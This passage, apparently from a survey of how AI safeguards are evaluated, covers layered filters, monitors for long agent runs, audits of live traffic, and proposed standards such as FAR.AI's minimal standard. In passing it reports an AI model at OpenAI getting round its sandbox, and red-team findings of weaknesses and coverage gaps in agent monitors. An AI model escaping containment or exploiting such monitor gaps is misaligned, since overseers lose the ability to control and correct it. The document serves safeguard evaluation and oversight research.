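| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 23 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 25 |

Filters this accurate would have caught about 52 of the 56 if their errors were independent. On its own, Granite-Guardian does slightly better than Ministral, but it would add much less to Qwen3Guard. The two general-purpose judges add more than the two specialised classifiers, perhaps because the classifiers were trained on similar data. Some of the shared misses may also be requests mislabelled as "harmful", in which case all the filters are correct on those.

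Yang's results probably overstate how well the rules work. The rules' developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and added rules after misses on another. On the third, the rules missed 52.9%. No attacker adapted to the checks, though someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person, and counting referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

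Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation probe and a separate classifier gave less similar scores than two separate classifiers did, and that the probe and classifier worked best together. They chose the weights for combining the scores on the same data they reported results on, which probably makes the combination look a little better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well, so the choice of weights can't explain much of the gain.

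A second filter also changes the number of false alarms. If either filter can block a message, two filters with false-positive rates of 0.3% wrongly block up to 0.6% of harmless messages. If both must agree to block a message, they wrongly block at most 0.3%, but a miss by either one lets a harmful message through. If each filter misses 5% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, the pair misses almost 10%.

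Real layers can also affect one another, for example when one rewrites the prompt before the next one receives it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* combined seven safeguards around a small open model. Separate tests of each safeguard implied that the full system would refuse 60% of the harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

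## Measuring monitors on long agent runs and live traffic

Most of the tests described so far score a system's verdict on a single text. An agent run can contain hundreds of model calls, tool calls and results, and each may look harmless on its own. If an agent reads a customer list, compresses a file and uploads it to an outside server, each step is ordinary, but together they may amount to theft. To judge the upload, a monitor needs information about what was in the file and whether the user was entitled to send it.

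### Scoring a run instead of a message

Evaluators can label each step of a run or the run as a whole, and the choice can greatly change a monitor's score. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and steps 20 to 29 are harmful. Monitor A flags only step 20, and monitor B flags only step 45, which is harmless. If any flag counts as detecting the run, both monitors caught it. If the evaluator scores individual steps, A caught one of the ten harmful steps, while B caught none and raised a false alarm.

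Scoring whole runs makes sense if a flag sends the entire record to a reviewer, who can find the harm even if the flag points to the wrong place. Scoring steps makes more sense if a flag pauses the agent, because B's flag would have come too late. The false alarm rate also depends on which unit is scored. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 5% of harmless runs with 50 steps and 39% of those with 500.

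Neither score measures whether an alert came in time, and the deadline depends on the action. An alert after an agent has deleted a database may help a company restore the data and suspend the user, but it can't prevent the deletion. A monitor that reviews sessions only after they end can't prevent anything during those sessions, however accurate it is, but it can reveal a pattern of misconduct that the company can then correct.

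### The MACHIAVELLI test of 2024

Dorn and colleagues built an early test for trace monitors from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games. Each scene in the games is rated for harms such as lying, trespassing or physical injury. A language model played the games with an instruction to behave either as morally or as immorally as possible. This produced 200 traces, half under each instruction, with about 33,600 model calls. The researchers then removed the instruction from each trace, and a detector had to identify which one the agent had received.

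Their own detector adds up the harm in a run so far and compares it with the average for 100 agents that choose their actions at random in the same game:

$$\text{flag if}\quad \frac{h_t}{H_t} > \tau_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's total harm up to step $t$, $H_t$ is the random agents' average, and $\tau_t$ is the threshold for that step. The comparison with random agents is necessary because some games offer few harmless options, so even an agent told to behave well ends up with a high total.

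After 80 steps, the detector had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97. This measure averages precision over all possible detection rates. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of positive cases, which was 0.5 here. The score was already above 0.9 after step 29, so the detector could usually tell the two groups apart early in a game.

However, detecting the instruction is only a proxy for detecting harm. An agent told to behave badly may get few opportunities to do so. A monitor would also lose points for correctly flagging a harmful mistake by an agent told to behave well.

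The detector also had information that a real monitor wouldn't have. It used the games' own harm ratings instead of reading the text, and it needed 100 extra playthroughs of each game for comparison. Dorn and colleagues present the detector as a check that progress on the test is possible. They also report that GPT-4 moderates ordinary content well but did less well at supervising agents in these games.

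The traces are limited too. The agent chose each action from the current scene, with no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't carry out a plan over many steps. Catching such plans is one of the main reasons to monitor whole traces.

### A probe tested on parts of a run

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a November 2026 study by researchers at Reflection AI, uses more realistic runs and scores them in both units. It describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which reads the activations of the company's Beam model at every token and carries a summary of earlier tokens forward. The study tests the probe on 6,282 conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. About half came from deployment data, and most of the others came from an automated attacker that tried to get agents to do something harmful in real or simulated computer environments.

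To locate the harm, a language model divided each conversation into chunks, each with a distinct request, action or explanation. A model judge then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, given everything that came before it. If an answer was uncertain, the judge answered more specific questions or followed both branches. A chunk received a label only if every branch led to the same verdict. The researchers scored only the labeled chunks, so the results exclude cases where the judge's verdict was inconsistent.

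They compared the probe with three general-purpose judges and set every threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless runs in a separate validation set:

| Detector | Harmful chunks flagged | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

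The probe leads Kimi K3 by 20 points on chunks but by only 1.5 points on runs. A harmful run in this test has about nine harmful chunks on average, and a detector has to flag only one of them for the run to count as detected. An operator who wants to interrupt the agent at the right moment would therefore gain much more accuracy from the probe than one who only wants to know which runs to review. The probe also needs far less computation.

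The choice of unit can change which probe ranks higher. The researchers trained otherwise identical probes on either chunk labels or a single label per run, then measured each by a version of AUC limited to false-positive rates below 10%. In one pair, the probe trained on chunks scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, while the probe trained on whole runs scored 0.641. At finding harmful runs, the probe trained on whole runs was slightly ahead, 0.958 to 0.947.

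The labels probably also explain part of the probe's 20-point lead on chunks. The same labelling procedure, which relied on a model judge, produced both the probe's training labels and the test's answers, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that judge. The probe had learned how the procedure applied the policy from more than a million examples, while Kimi K3 received only a prompt describing the policy and had one call per chunk.

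The judge also made mistakes. In harmful runs, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks that the judge had labeled harmless, compared with 0.8% of chunks in harmless runs. When the researchers read these flagged chunks, many appeared to be harmful. The probe's actual false-positive rate is therefore probably lower than published. But the researchers checked only chunks that the probe had flagged. A harmful chunk that both the judge and the probe missed still counts as a correct decision, so the actual detection rate could be below 93.1%.

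The study also reports when the first alert came in each of the 2,828 harmful runs:

| First alert | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| During the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
| After the first harmful chunk | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

So the detection rate of 94.1% includes many runs in which the alert came after the first harmful chunk. Some of these alerts may still have been useful, because the first harmful chunk can be the user's request, and a later alert could still stop the agent from carrying it out. The early alerts are also hard to interpret, because they fell on chunks labelled harmless. The probe may have picked up a real warning sign, the judge may have missed some harm, or the alert may have been a false alarm in a run that happened to be harmful. The run score counts all three as successes. To measure prevention, the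 labels would have to mark the first irreversible action.

The source of the runs also matters. With the 5% setting, the probe caught 97.8% of harmful runs from the automated attacker and 92.5% of those from deployment. With thresholds set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation runs, it caught 92.1% and 72.7%. Testing only on synthetic runs would have badly overestimated how well the stricter setting works on deployment data.

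At the 5% false-positive setting, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection of real users' work. The harmless runs in the main test were harder to tell from misuse, so that test's false-positive rate is a poor estimate of how often the probe would interrupt an ordinary programmer.

### Guardrails that don't recognise harm in traces

Instead of building a trace monitor, an operator might try to use a guardrail designed for single messages. *UniGuard*, published in October 2026, tested several on ATBench, a benchmark of long agent runs, and on PolicyGuardBench, in which the guardrail has to judge an agent's behaviour against a written policy. These are the F1 scores:

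| Guardrail | Designed for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent traces | 71.1 | 60.6 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 |

Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3Guard model, scored 85.2 on the ordinary prompts in WildGuardTest. On ATBench, it caught only about 5% of the unsafe runs when at least half of its flags had to be correct. The specialised guardrails do well on the material they were built for, but PolicyGuard's score of 87.6 does not predict its failure on agent traces.

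The researchers trained UniGuard from Qwen3Guard-0.6B using 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. A language model rewrote each case as a longer conversation, an agent's trace and a trace of several agents working together. Training then pushed the guardrail to represent all versions of a case similarly. The full training raised F1 on ATBench from 9.8 to 66.4 and lowered the average on prompt and response benchmarks by only 0.35 points. Training on the same data without the matching step or the accompanying calibration step raised ATBench F1 to 46.7. Much of the original failure therefore came from the unfamiliar format rather than the model's small size.

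An F1 of 66.4 isn't good evidence that a monitor is usable, because a monitor that flagged every run would score 66.7 if half the runs were unsafe.

UniGuard's confidence was much more reliable than AgentDoG's, with a calibration error on ATBench of 7.9 points against 33.6. An operator who wants to send only uncertain cases to a reviewer might therefore prefer UniGuard despite its lower F1. But its training traces are synthetic, and the UniGuard paper doesn't claim that it can handle tools or kinds of harm absent from those traces.

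### Why misses stay hidden in live traffic

In all these tests, the evaluators had labels for both flagged and unflagged items. In a live service, people usually look only at what the monitor flags. Tarre reports, for example, that OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. The reviewers can count how many of those flags were correct, but nobody has a list of the harmful sessions the monitor missed.

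Suppose a service handles a million messages, its monitor flags 1,000, and reviewers find that 600 of those are harmful. The monitor's precision is 60%, but its detection rate could be almost anything, because the other 999,000 messages might include thousands of harmful ones or none.

To estimate the misses, the operator has to review a random sample of unflagged messages. If $T$ flagged messages are harmful, $U$ messages are unflagged, and a random sample of $n$ unflagged messages contains $k$ harmful ones, the estimated detection rate is

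$$\hat d = \frac{T}{T + \frac{k}{n}\,U}$$

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged messages and find one that is harmful. This suggests that the monitor missed about 100 of the 999,000, so the estimated detection rate is 600 out of 700, or 86%. But one case is very little evidence. The true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 557, so the 95% range for the detection rate runs from 52% to over 99%. Here is how the estimate changes with other results:

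| Unflagged messages reviewed | Harmful ones found | Estimated detection rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 62% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 86% | 52% to over 99% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 75% | 45% to 96% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 86% | 77% to 93% |

In a sample of 10,000 messages, finding one more harmful message moves the estimate by more than ten points, and that message could be a reviewer's mistake. If reviewers wrongly judge one in 10,000 harmless messages to be harmful, they will report about one harmful message in a sample of this size even if the monitor missed nothing.

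Larger samples take many hours to review. At a minute per message, 10,000 messages take about 170 hours and 100,000 take nearly 1,700. Agent runs take much longer. A person might need an hour to read a 19,000-token run, so auditing 10,000 of them would take about five years of full-time work. A language model could read them faster, but its own misses would affect the result.

Operators can concentrate on messages that the monitor scored just below its threshold, where misses are probably more common. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages and find 20 harmful ones, which suggests 80 misses in that group. They also read 5,000 of the remaining 979,000 and find none. By the rule of three, that remainder could still contain nearly 590 misses. The audit finds examples for retraining efficiently, but it narrows the range for the detection rate only if low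 scores mean low risk, which is part of what the operator is trying to find out.

Another method is to add known harmful cases to the traffic and count how many the monitor flags. This precisely measures detection of the planted cases, but not of harms that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An operator needs both kinds of evidence, because only an audit of real traffic can reveal a kind of misconduct that the test designers didn't expect.

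### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Random audits require somebody to read users' messages, and many customers don't allow this. Some AI services promise business customers that they will keep no data or that no employee will have access to it. Faulkner and colleagues, working at Microsoft, designed CorrectGuard for this situation. A second model, which they call a correctness model, receives a message and the guardrail's verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right:

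$$c(x,\hat y) = P(y=\hat y \mid x,\hat y)$$

where $x$ is the message, $\hat y$ the guardrail's verdict and $y$ the correct label. The correctness model learns from public data with known labels. It needs no access to the inner workings of the guardrail, so it could be used with a commercial product that returns only "harmful" or "harmless".

The researchers used 13 public datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to extract information, and ordinary harmless prompts. They ran three guardrails on all of them and recorded which verdicts were correct. Then they held out each dataset in turn and trained the correctness model on the other 12.

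They tried three main approaches: giving GPT-5.4 instructions and ten examples of correct and incorrect verdicts, fine-tuning a smaller language model, and training a small network on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For customers who don't want even a machine to read their messages, the researchers also tested a "fingerprint" of each message, made by removing personal details, reducing each of the embedding's 3,072 numbers to a single bit and adding random noise.

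The comparison is with a model that trusts every verdict, whose accuracy is the same as the guardrail's. These are averages over the 13 held-out datasets, with the best of three GPT-5.4 set-ups for each guardrail:

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | GPT-5.4's accuracy at judging verdicts | Gain in points | Datasets with a gain | Change with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 25.8 | 11 of 13 | +0.9 |
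| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 82.7% | 13.6 | 9 of 13 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 78.9% | 11.2 | 6 of 13 | −0.5 |

The gain of more than 25 points was for the weakest guardrail. For Qwen3Guard-8B, GPT-5.4 improved the average considerably but did no better than blind trust on seven of the 13 datasets. The fine-tuned models also transferred unevenly. One based on Phi-4 raised the average for all three guardrails, by 7 to 15 points, while one based on Llama 3.1 lowered it for two of them. An operator whose traffic resembles none of these datasets can't tell in advance whether a correctness model will help.

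Judging a verdict is also more like ordinary moderation than it sounds. If GPT-5.4 rejects a verdict of "harmless", it is in effect classifying the message as harmful. Reversing every verdict it rejects would therefore produce a new filter with the accuracy shown in the third column. Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better judge than a guardrail with two billion parameters. Faulkner and colleagues don't compare their method with GPT-5.4 classifying the messages directly, so it isn't clear how much showing it the guardrail's verdict helps.

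Correctness models can be useful even when they often get individual cases wrong, because an operator can use their scores to decide which verdicts to check. When the fine-tuned Phi-4 model ranked the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard, the top fifth were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. Across the three guardrails, the best rankings could select a group of 24% to 36% of verdicts in which at most 10% were wrong, compared with 33% to 44% of all verdicts. The fingerprints were much weaker, and for two of the guardrails they could select less than 2% of verdicts at that error rate.

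These cut-offs come from the test labels, though. An operator without labels could rank the verdicts but wouldn't know where in the ranking the error rate reaches 10%. The scores can't replace the labels, because even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 points on average. GPT-5.4, the most accurate at judging single verdicts, returned no probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend CorrectGuard for ranking verdicts and deciding which to accept, not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy.

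### Who checks the second model

A correctness model needs validation as much as the guardrail does. Testing it on held-out datasets shows how well it transfers between public datasets, but live traffic differs from all of them. Most of the 13 datasets consist largely or partly of attacks, and the guardrails misjudged about a third or more of their contents. On a live service where nearly every message is harmless, a guardrail might be right 99.9% of the time. If the correctness model wrongly rejected 5% of correct verdicts, the estimated error rate would be about 5% when the true rate was 0.1%.

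The instructions for GPT-5.4 partly address this by stating that the examples contain roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts and that the real proportion may be very different. They can't give the real proportion, because nobody knows it. OpenOrca, the only dataset in the study made up entirely of ordinary harmless prompts, was one of two on which the GPT-5.4 set-ups brought no improvement in the study's most favourable results. When a guardrail is already right on nearly all such prompts, the second model has few errors to correct, and each correct verdict it rejects lowers accuracy.

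The guardrail and the correctness model may also miss the same attacks, as layered filters often do. If both fail to recognise a new kind of attack, the correctness model will mark the guardrail's wrong verdict as correct, and the operator will see no sign of the error. Adding a third model to check the second would help only if the third made different mistakes.

Someone eventually has to label real messages. A company could use traffic from customers who agree to share it, though they may differ from customers who don't. It could also ask a customer to review a random sample on the customer's own computers and return only the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts. Even a few hundred labelled verdicts would show whether the correctness model rejects far too many harmless cases. They would be much less useful for measuring rare misses, for the same reason that the audit of 10,000 messages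 was.

### How much activity the monitor receives

A monitor can't detect anything in runs that never reach it. The share of all harmful activity that it catches is

$$d_{\text{overall}} = c_h \times d$$

where $d$ is the detection rate on the activity it receives and $c_h$ is the share of harmful activity that it receives. Published detection rates usually give only $d$.

Coverage by volume is easier to measure than $c_h$. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated that 75% to 94% of one class of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, compared with 99.2% of internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. If harmful runs were spread evenly across traffic, a monitor that caught 95% of the harmful runs it received would catch between 71% and 89% of all harmful runs in the first class and 94% in Codex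 traffic. But if half of the harmful Codex runs were in the 0.8% of traffic outside the monitor's reach, it would catch fewer than half of all harmful Codex runs.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman report that the METR exercise also found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood in July 2026. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

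Coverage can also be incomplete within a run. A general-purpose judge can read only a limited amount of text, so the researchers in the cyber-misuse study trimmed the earlier context to fit. If a user's lie about owning a server falls outside the part the judge receives, a later command to erase that server may look legitimate, yet the run still counts as monitored.

Random audits have the same weakness if operators draw the sample from the monitor's records, because those records omit unmonitored runs. A better sample would come from an independent record of activity, such as billing data or server logs. Auditors could then count the runs that never reached the monitor separately from those it received but failed to flag. Retraining the monitor might reduce the number of runs it fails to flag, but not the number that never reach it.

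## Attempts at a common method and what holds them back

Since 2024, several groups have proposed common ways to test guardrails or the wider set of safeguards around a model. Bassani and Sanchez, in *GuardBench*, combined 40 safety datasets into one test for guardrails. The UK AI Security Institute published five principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, then worked out how a developer could get from such an evaluation to a decision about release. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) FAR.AI added its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026. Each proposal settles some parts of an evaluation and leaves others open:

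| | GuardBench | The Institute's principles | Example safety case | Minimal Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | A guardrail on its own | Whatever safeguards the developer plans to use | A whole system, with account bans tested separately | A hosted model with its safeguards |
| Policy | Each dataset's own | The developer's own | Requests that experts choose for one route to harm | Requests about weapons and cyberattacks |
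| Attacker | Only attacks already in the datasets | The developer has to say | A paid team, more skilled than the expected misusers | 67 known techniques, without adaptation |
| Metric | F1 | Open | Time needed to get harmful requests answered | Number of universal jailbreaks found |
| Decision | Open | The developer justifies its own | Release only below a chosen level of risk | Above or below the floor |

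### GuardBench and the companies that rank guardrails

Bassani and Sanchez work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, so they have no guardrail to sell. Five of their 40 datasets were new, and some of the questions are in French, German, Italian or Spanish. They rank guardrails by F1. They rejected the area under the precision-recall curve, which Dorn and colleagues had used for traces, because they found it gave too much weight to precision and hid low detection rates.

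GuardBench gives everyone the same data and metric, but its labels come from dozens of different policies. *Poly-Guard* (2025) criticises it for inheriting the limits of the datasets it collects and for lacking detailed categories. Developers face the same problem when they compare products, because datasets and guardrails define their categories in such incompatible ways that comparisons by category are unreliable, according to *AprielGuard* (2025). *Poly-Guard* offers more than 100,000 examples written from real safety policies in eight domains, including harmless examples that look harmful. This makes the labels easier to justify but does not help operators whose policies it does not cover.

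IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* shows why vendors welcome a test like GuardBench. IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places, and the best four scored 85% or 86%, compared with 76% to 82% for models from Nvidia and Meta. IBM had already tested the models itself and valued the result as outside confirmation, partly because GuardBench included datasets IBM hadn't used. But Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which placed third, caught only half of the harmful prompts in Young's study. In May 2025, the leaderboard's sections on detailed results and how to reproduce them still read "Coming soon".

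Guardrail companies also run rankings of their own. Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) compares more than 20 products in six areas, two of which, mentions of competitors and restricted topics, concern a company's business more than anyone's safety. *CircleGuardBench*, presented as a "new standard", has a category for academic cheating, so a guardrail whose policy allows such requests loses points there. The HiveTrace leaderboard combines the scores $S_j$ for $M$ groups of tests with a geometric mean:

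$$S = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M} S_j\right)^{1/M}$$

Suppose one guardrail scores 95, 95 and 20 on three groups, and another scores 70, 70 and 65. The arithmetic mean puts the first guardrail ahead, 70.0 to 68.3, but the geometric mean puts it well behind, 56.5 to 68.3. A vendor that designs a ranking can choose either formula and still report every result accurately.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, worked with Nvidia on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that included Nvidia's own models. The company says it conducted the analysis independently, and it published every prompt so others can repeat the test. Each guardrail classified 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, and the headline score is the unweighted average of its three F1 scores. Those scores aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of prompts that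 are harmful. About 7% of the prompts in one dataset, ToxicChat, are toxic, while 44% of those in another, XSTest, are unsafe. A filter that caught 90% of harmful prompts and flagged 5% of harmless ones in both would score about 70 on ToxicChat and 92 on XSTest.

The guardrails in that comparison also applied different policies. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard used their built-in policies, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma used policies written by Artificial Analysis. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four categories the model was designed for. This is a reasonable way to run products as their makers intend, but it means the ranking partly measures how well each policy matches the labels.

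### Five steps for a developer

The UK AI Security Institute proposes five steps for developers of advanced models who have to show that their safeguards against misuse are good enough. It also provides a template that turns the steps into questions.

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out cyberattacks". The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions.
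2. **Write a safeguards plan.** This lists system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards, which keep some people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working. Protection against theft of the model is outside the plan.
3. **Document the evidence.** The developer gathers results from attacks by experts, fixed datasets and automated attacks, on single safeguards or all of them together. Third parties should either collect some of this evidence or assess it.
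4. **Plan regular reassessment.** A safeguard that was adequate at release may fail once someone finds a new jailbreak.
5. **Decide whether all this is enough.** The developer writes a justification, lets relevant outsiders criticise it, and ideally publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

A developer who follows these steps has to say what any detection rate it presents is supposed to prove. But two developers could follow all five steps and still produce results that nobody can compare, because each writes its own requirement and chooses its own evidence. The word "prevent" in a requirement is also a problem. Taken literally, it means that no attack ever succeeds, and UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. A usable requirement therefore has to state how much effort an attack should take. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations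 actionable* accordingly asks which metrics developers should use and where they should set thresholds for a given level of risk.

### From attacker effort to a decision

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the Institute, answer that question for a hypothetical developer. The developer worries that novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, will try to use its assistant to cause large-scale harm. Experts write harmful requests that such a person would make along the way. A red team, paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get those requests answered. For each red-team member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting round the safeguards. An answer counts in full only if it is as helpful as one from the unprotected model.

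Account bans would interrupt this work constantly, so the developer tests them separately. When red-team members would have been banned, the developer tells them so, but lets them keep their accounts and adds time to their totals instead. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the team can't try.

The developer then feeds the curves into an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. In any scenario, the expected damage per year is

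$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend. The uplift is $R$ with the protected assistant minus $R$ with no assistant at all. Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

$$p_{\text{protected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

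Here $r$ is the number of requests, $Q$ the number a novice makes per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ the total time spent evading safeguards to get $r$ answers. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by making some people give up, so they never stop someone with unlimited patience.

Suppose a novice needs answers to 300 requests and makes five a day, so the unprotected assistant would bring them to the decisive point after 60 days. They then have a 10% chance of success, and no chance if they stop earlier. If evading the safeguards takes another 90 days, they reach that point on day 150. Suppose also that there are two attempts a year, that none could succeed without the assistant, and that the time novices persist follows an exponential distribution with an average of 60 days. These are invented numbers, but they show how sensitive the answer is:

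| Scenario | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.074 |
| Evasion takes 90 days | 0.016 |
| Evasion takes 45 days | 0.035 |
| Evasion takes 90 days, but there are four attempts a year | 0.033 |
| Evasion takes 90 days, but novices persist for 120 days on average | 0.057 |

If the developer accepts at most 0.03 successes a year, it can release only in the case shown in the second row. A red team could find out whether evasion takes 45 days or 90, but not how many people will try or how long they will persist, and a mistake about either of those would change the decision just as easily.

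Only one of the model's seven inputs, $E(r)$, comes from attacking the safeguards. Threat experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time novices will invest and their chance of success without AI. They also use capability tests to help estimate $Q$ and the success curve for the unprotected assistant. Even $E(r)$ is partly an estimate, because the developer must extrapolate from a few red-team members to everyone who might try.

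Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their modelling assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err towards overestimating risk. One such assumption is that attempts are independent, although a jailbreak posted online could help many novices at once. Another is that novices ask the same questions in the same order whether or not safeguards get in the way. They describe their work as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but say that an uncertain model is usually better than none. However, if every estimate is pessimistic, the model will keep producing false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

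Their case also covers the period after release. The red team, perhaps with outsiders who earn bounties, keeps looking for jailbreaks, and the developer promises to fix a dangerous deployment within one month. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made all safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed a long time to finish their projects. A month would be far too long if a few answers were enough to cause serious harm within days, and the researchers leave that scenario as an open problem. The method therefore suits a long biological project much better than a quick cyberattack.

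### A floor for the whole industry

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard avoids all these estimates. A model meets it if no known or readily discoverable combination of the listed techniques reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose this level because companies can reach it with publicly described defences that competitors already use. A model that fails is therefore demonstrably behind the state of the art, but one that passes may still be unsafe. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that companies have usually compared a new model's safeguards with its predecessor's, which doesn't show how they compare with those of rival models. It suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

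The rule is less precise than the test behind it. Whether a jailbreak is "readily discoverable" depends on how hard someone looks, and an evaluator who tried 100,000 combinations instead of FAR.AI's 1,500 might fail a model that FAR.AI had passed. The standard also depends on which defences the industry has deployed, not on how much harm a jailbreak could do. If capabilities grew faster than the best available defences, a model could meet the standard and still be too dangerous to release. The safety case bases its threshold on expected harm, which makes more sense in principle, but outside evaluators can't test that threshold in two weeks.

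### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders who test a service through its public interface, as FAR.AI did, can't separate the effect of its filters from that of the model's training. The Institute accepts that some safeguard details are commercially sensitive and says developers needn't share everything with everyone. Companies also have a security reason to prevent direct access to a filter, because anyone who had it could search for wordings the filter misses without also having to get past the model.

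Companies invite some outsiders to test their systems. The Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking internal monitors. METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring also relied on access that OpenAI granted. Outsiders learn more from such exercises than they can from any public benchmark. But because access is voluntary, each company can decide which systems outsiders test and when, so the results are hard to turn into a ranking.

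More often, a company tests its own system and reports a summary. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that got round its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and had restored access weeks later with a new monitor. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes OpenAI as saying that it replayed a small set of past cases and found that the monitor caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. The post objects that OpenAI based its decision to restore access on a standard that nobody had formalised. Replaying real incidents is a sensible test, and a monitor that failed it would clearly be inadequate. But the quoted passage gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or number of cases, and OpenAI already knew about the cases it replayed.

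Whether to publish test data is a harder choice, since a public test can leak into training data and a secret one is difficult to verify. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and gave full transcripts only to the companies concerned, so most readers have to trust its judgement that an answer was harmful. Pressure for more openness is growing, and *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls on one of the main machine-learning conferences to require it. Full openness would be dangerous, though, for instructions on making weapons.

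In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) try a compromise for tests of whole models. They publish their code and data but score models only on altered versions of 1,188 public test items. Each item appears with four kinds of rewording and in a simulated workplace with documents and earlier messages. However, altering the items creates a new source of error. A person who compared a sample of altered items with the originals, without knowing how they had been made, judged that 83% still tested the same harm.

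The same study shows that even a fully open test leaves room for choice. Scoring each item by its worst result instead of its average lowered scores by 14 to 37 points across 18 models. A worst-case score is useful because an attacker needs only one wording that works, but it also falls automatically as testers add wordings. A model that handled each of five wordings safely 90% of the time, independently, would have an average score of 90 and a worst-case score of 59. Two evaluators could therefore use the same items and the same scoring rule and still get different scores because one tried more wordings.

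Whatever the method, results go out of date quickly. FAR.AI began testing four flagship models in the week of 29 June 2026, and by the week of 13 July three of them had newer versions to test. Grok 4.5 resisted the ten expert-designed attacks that had worked across biology on Grok 4.3, but it was about as vulnerable or more vulnerable in the other four areas. The developer in the example safety case updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. A certificate for one version would provide little evidence about the system in use a month later, so the Institute, FAR.AI, and Clymer and colleagues all call for repeated testing.

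### What the law and standards bodies require

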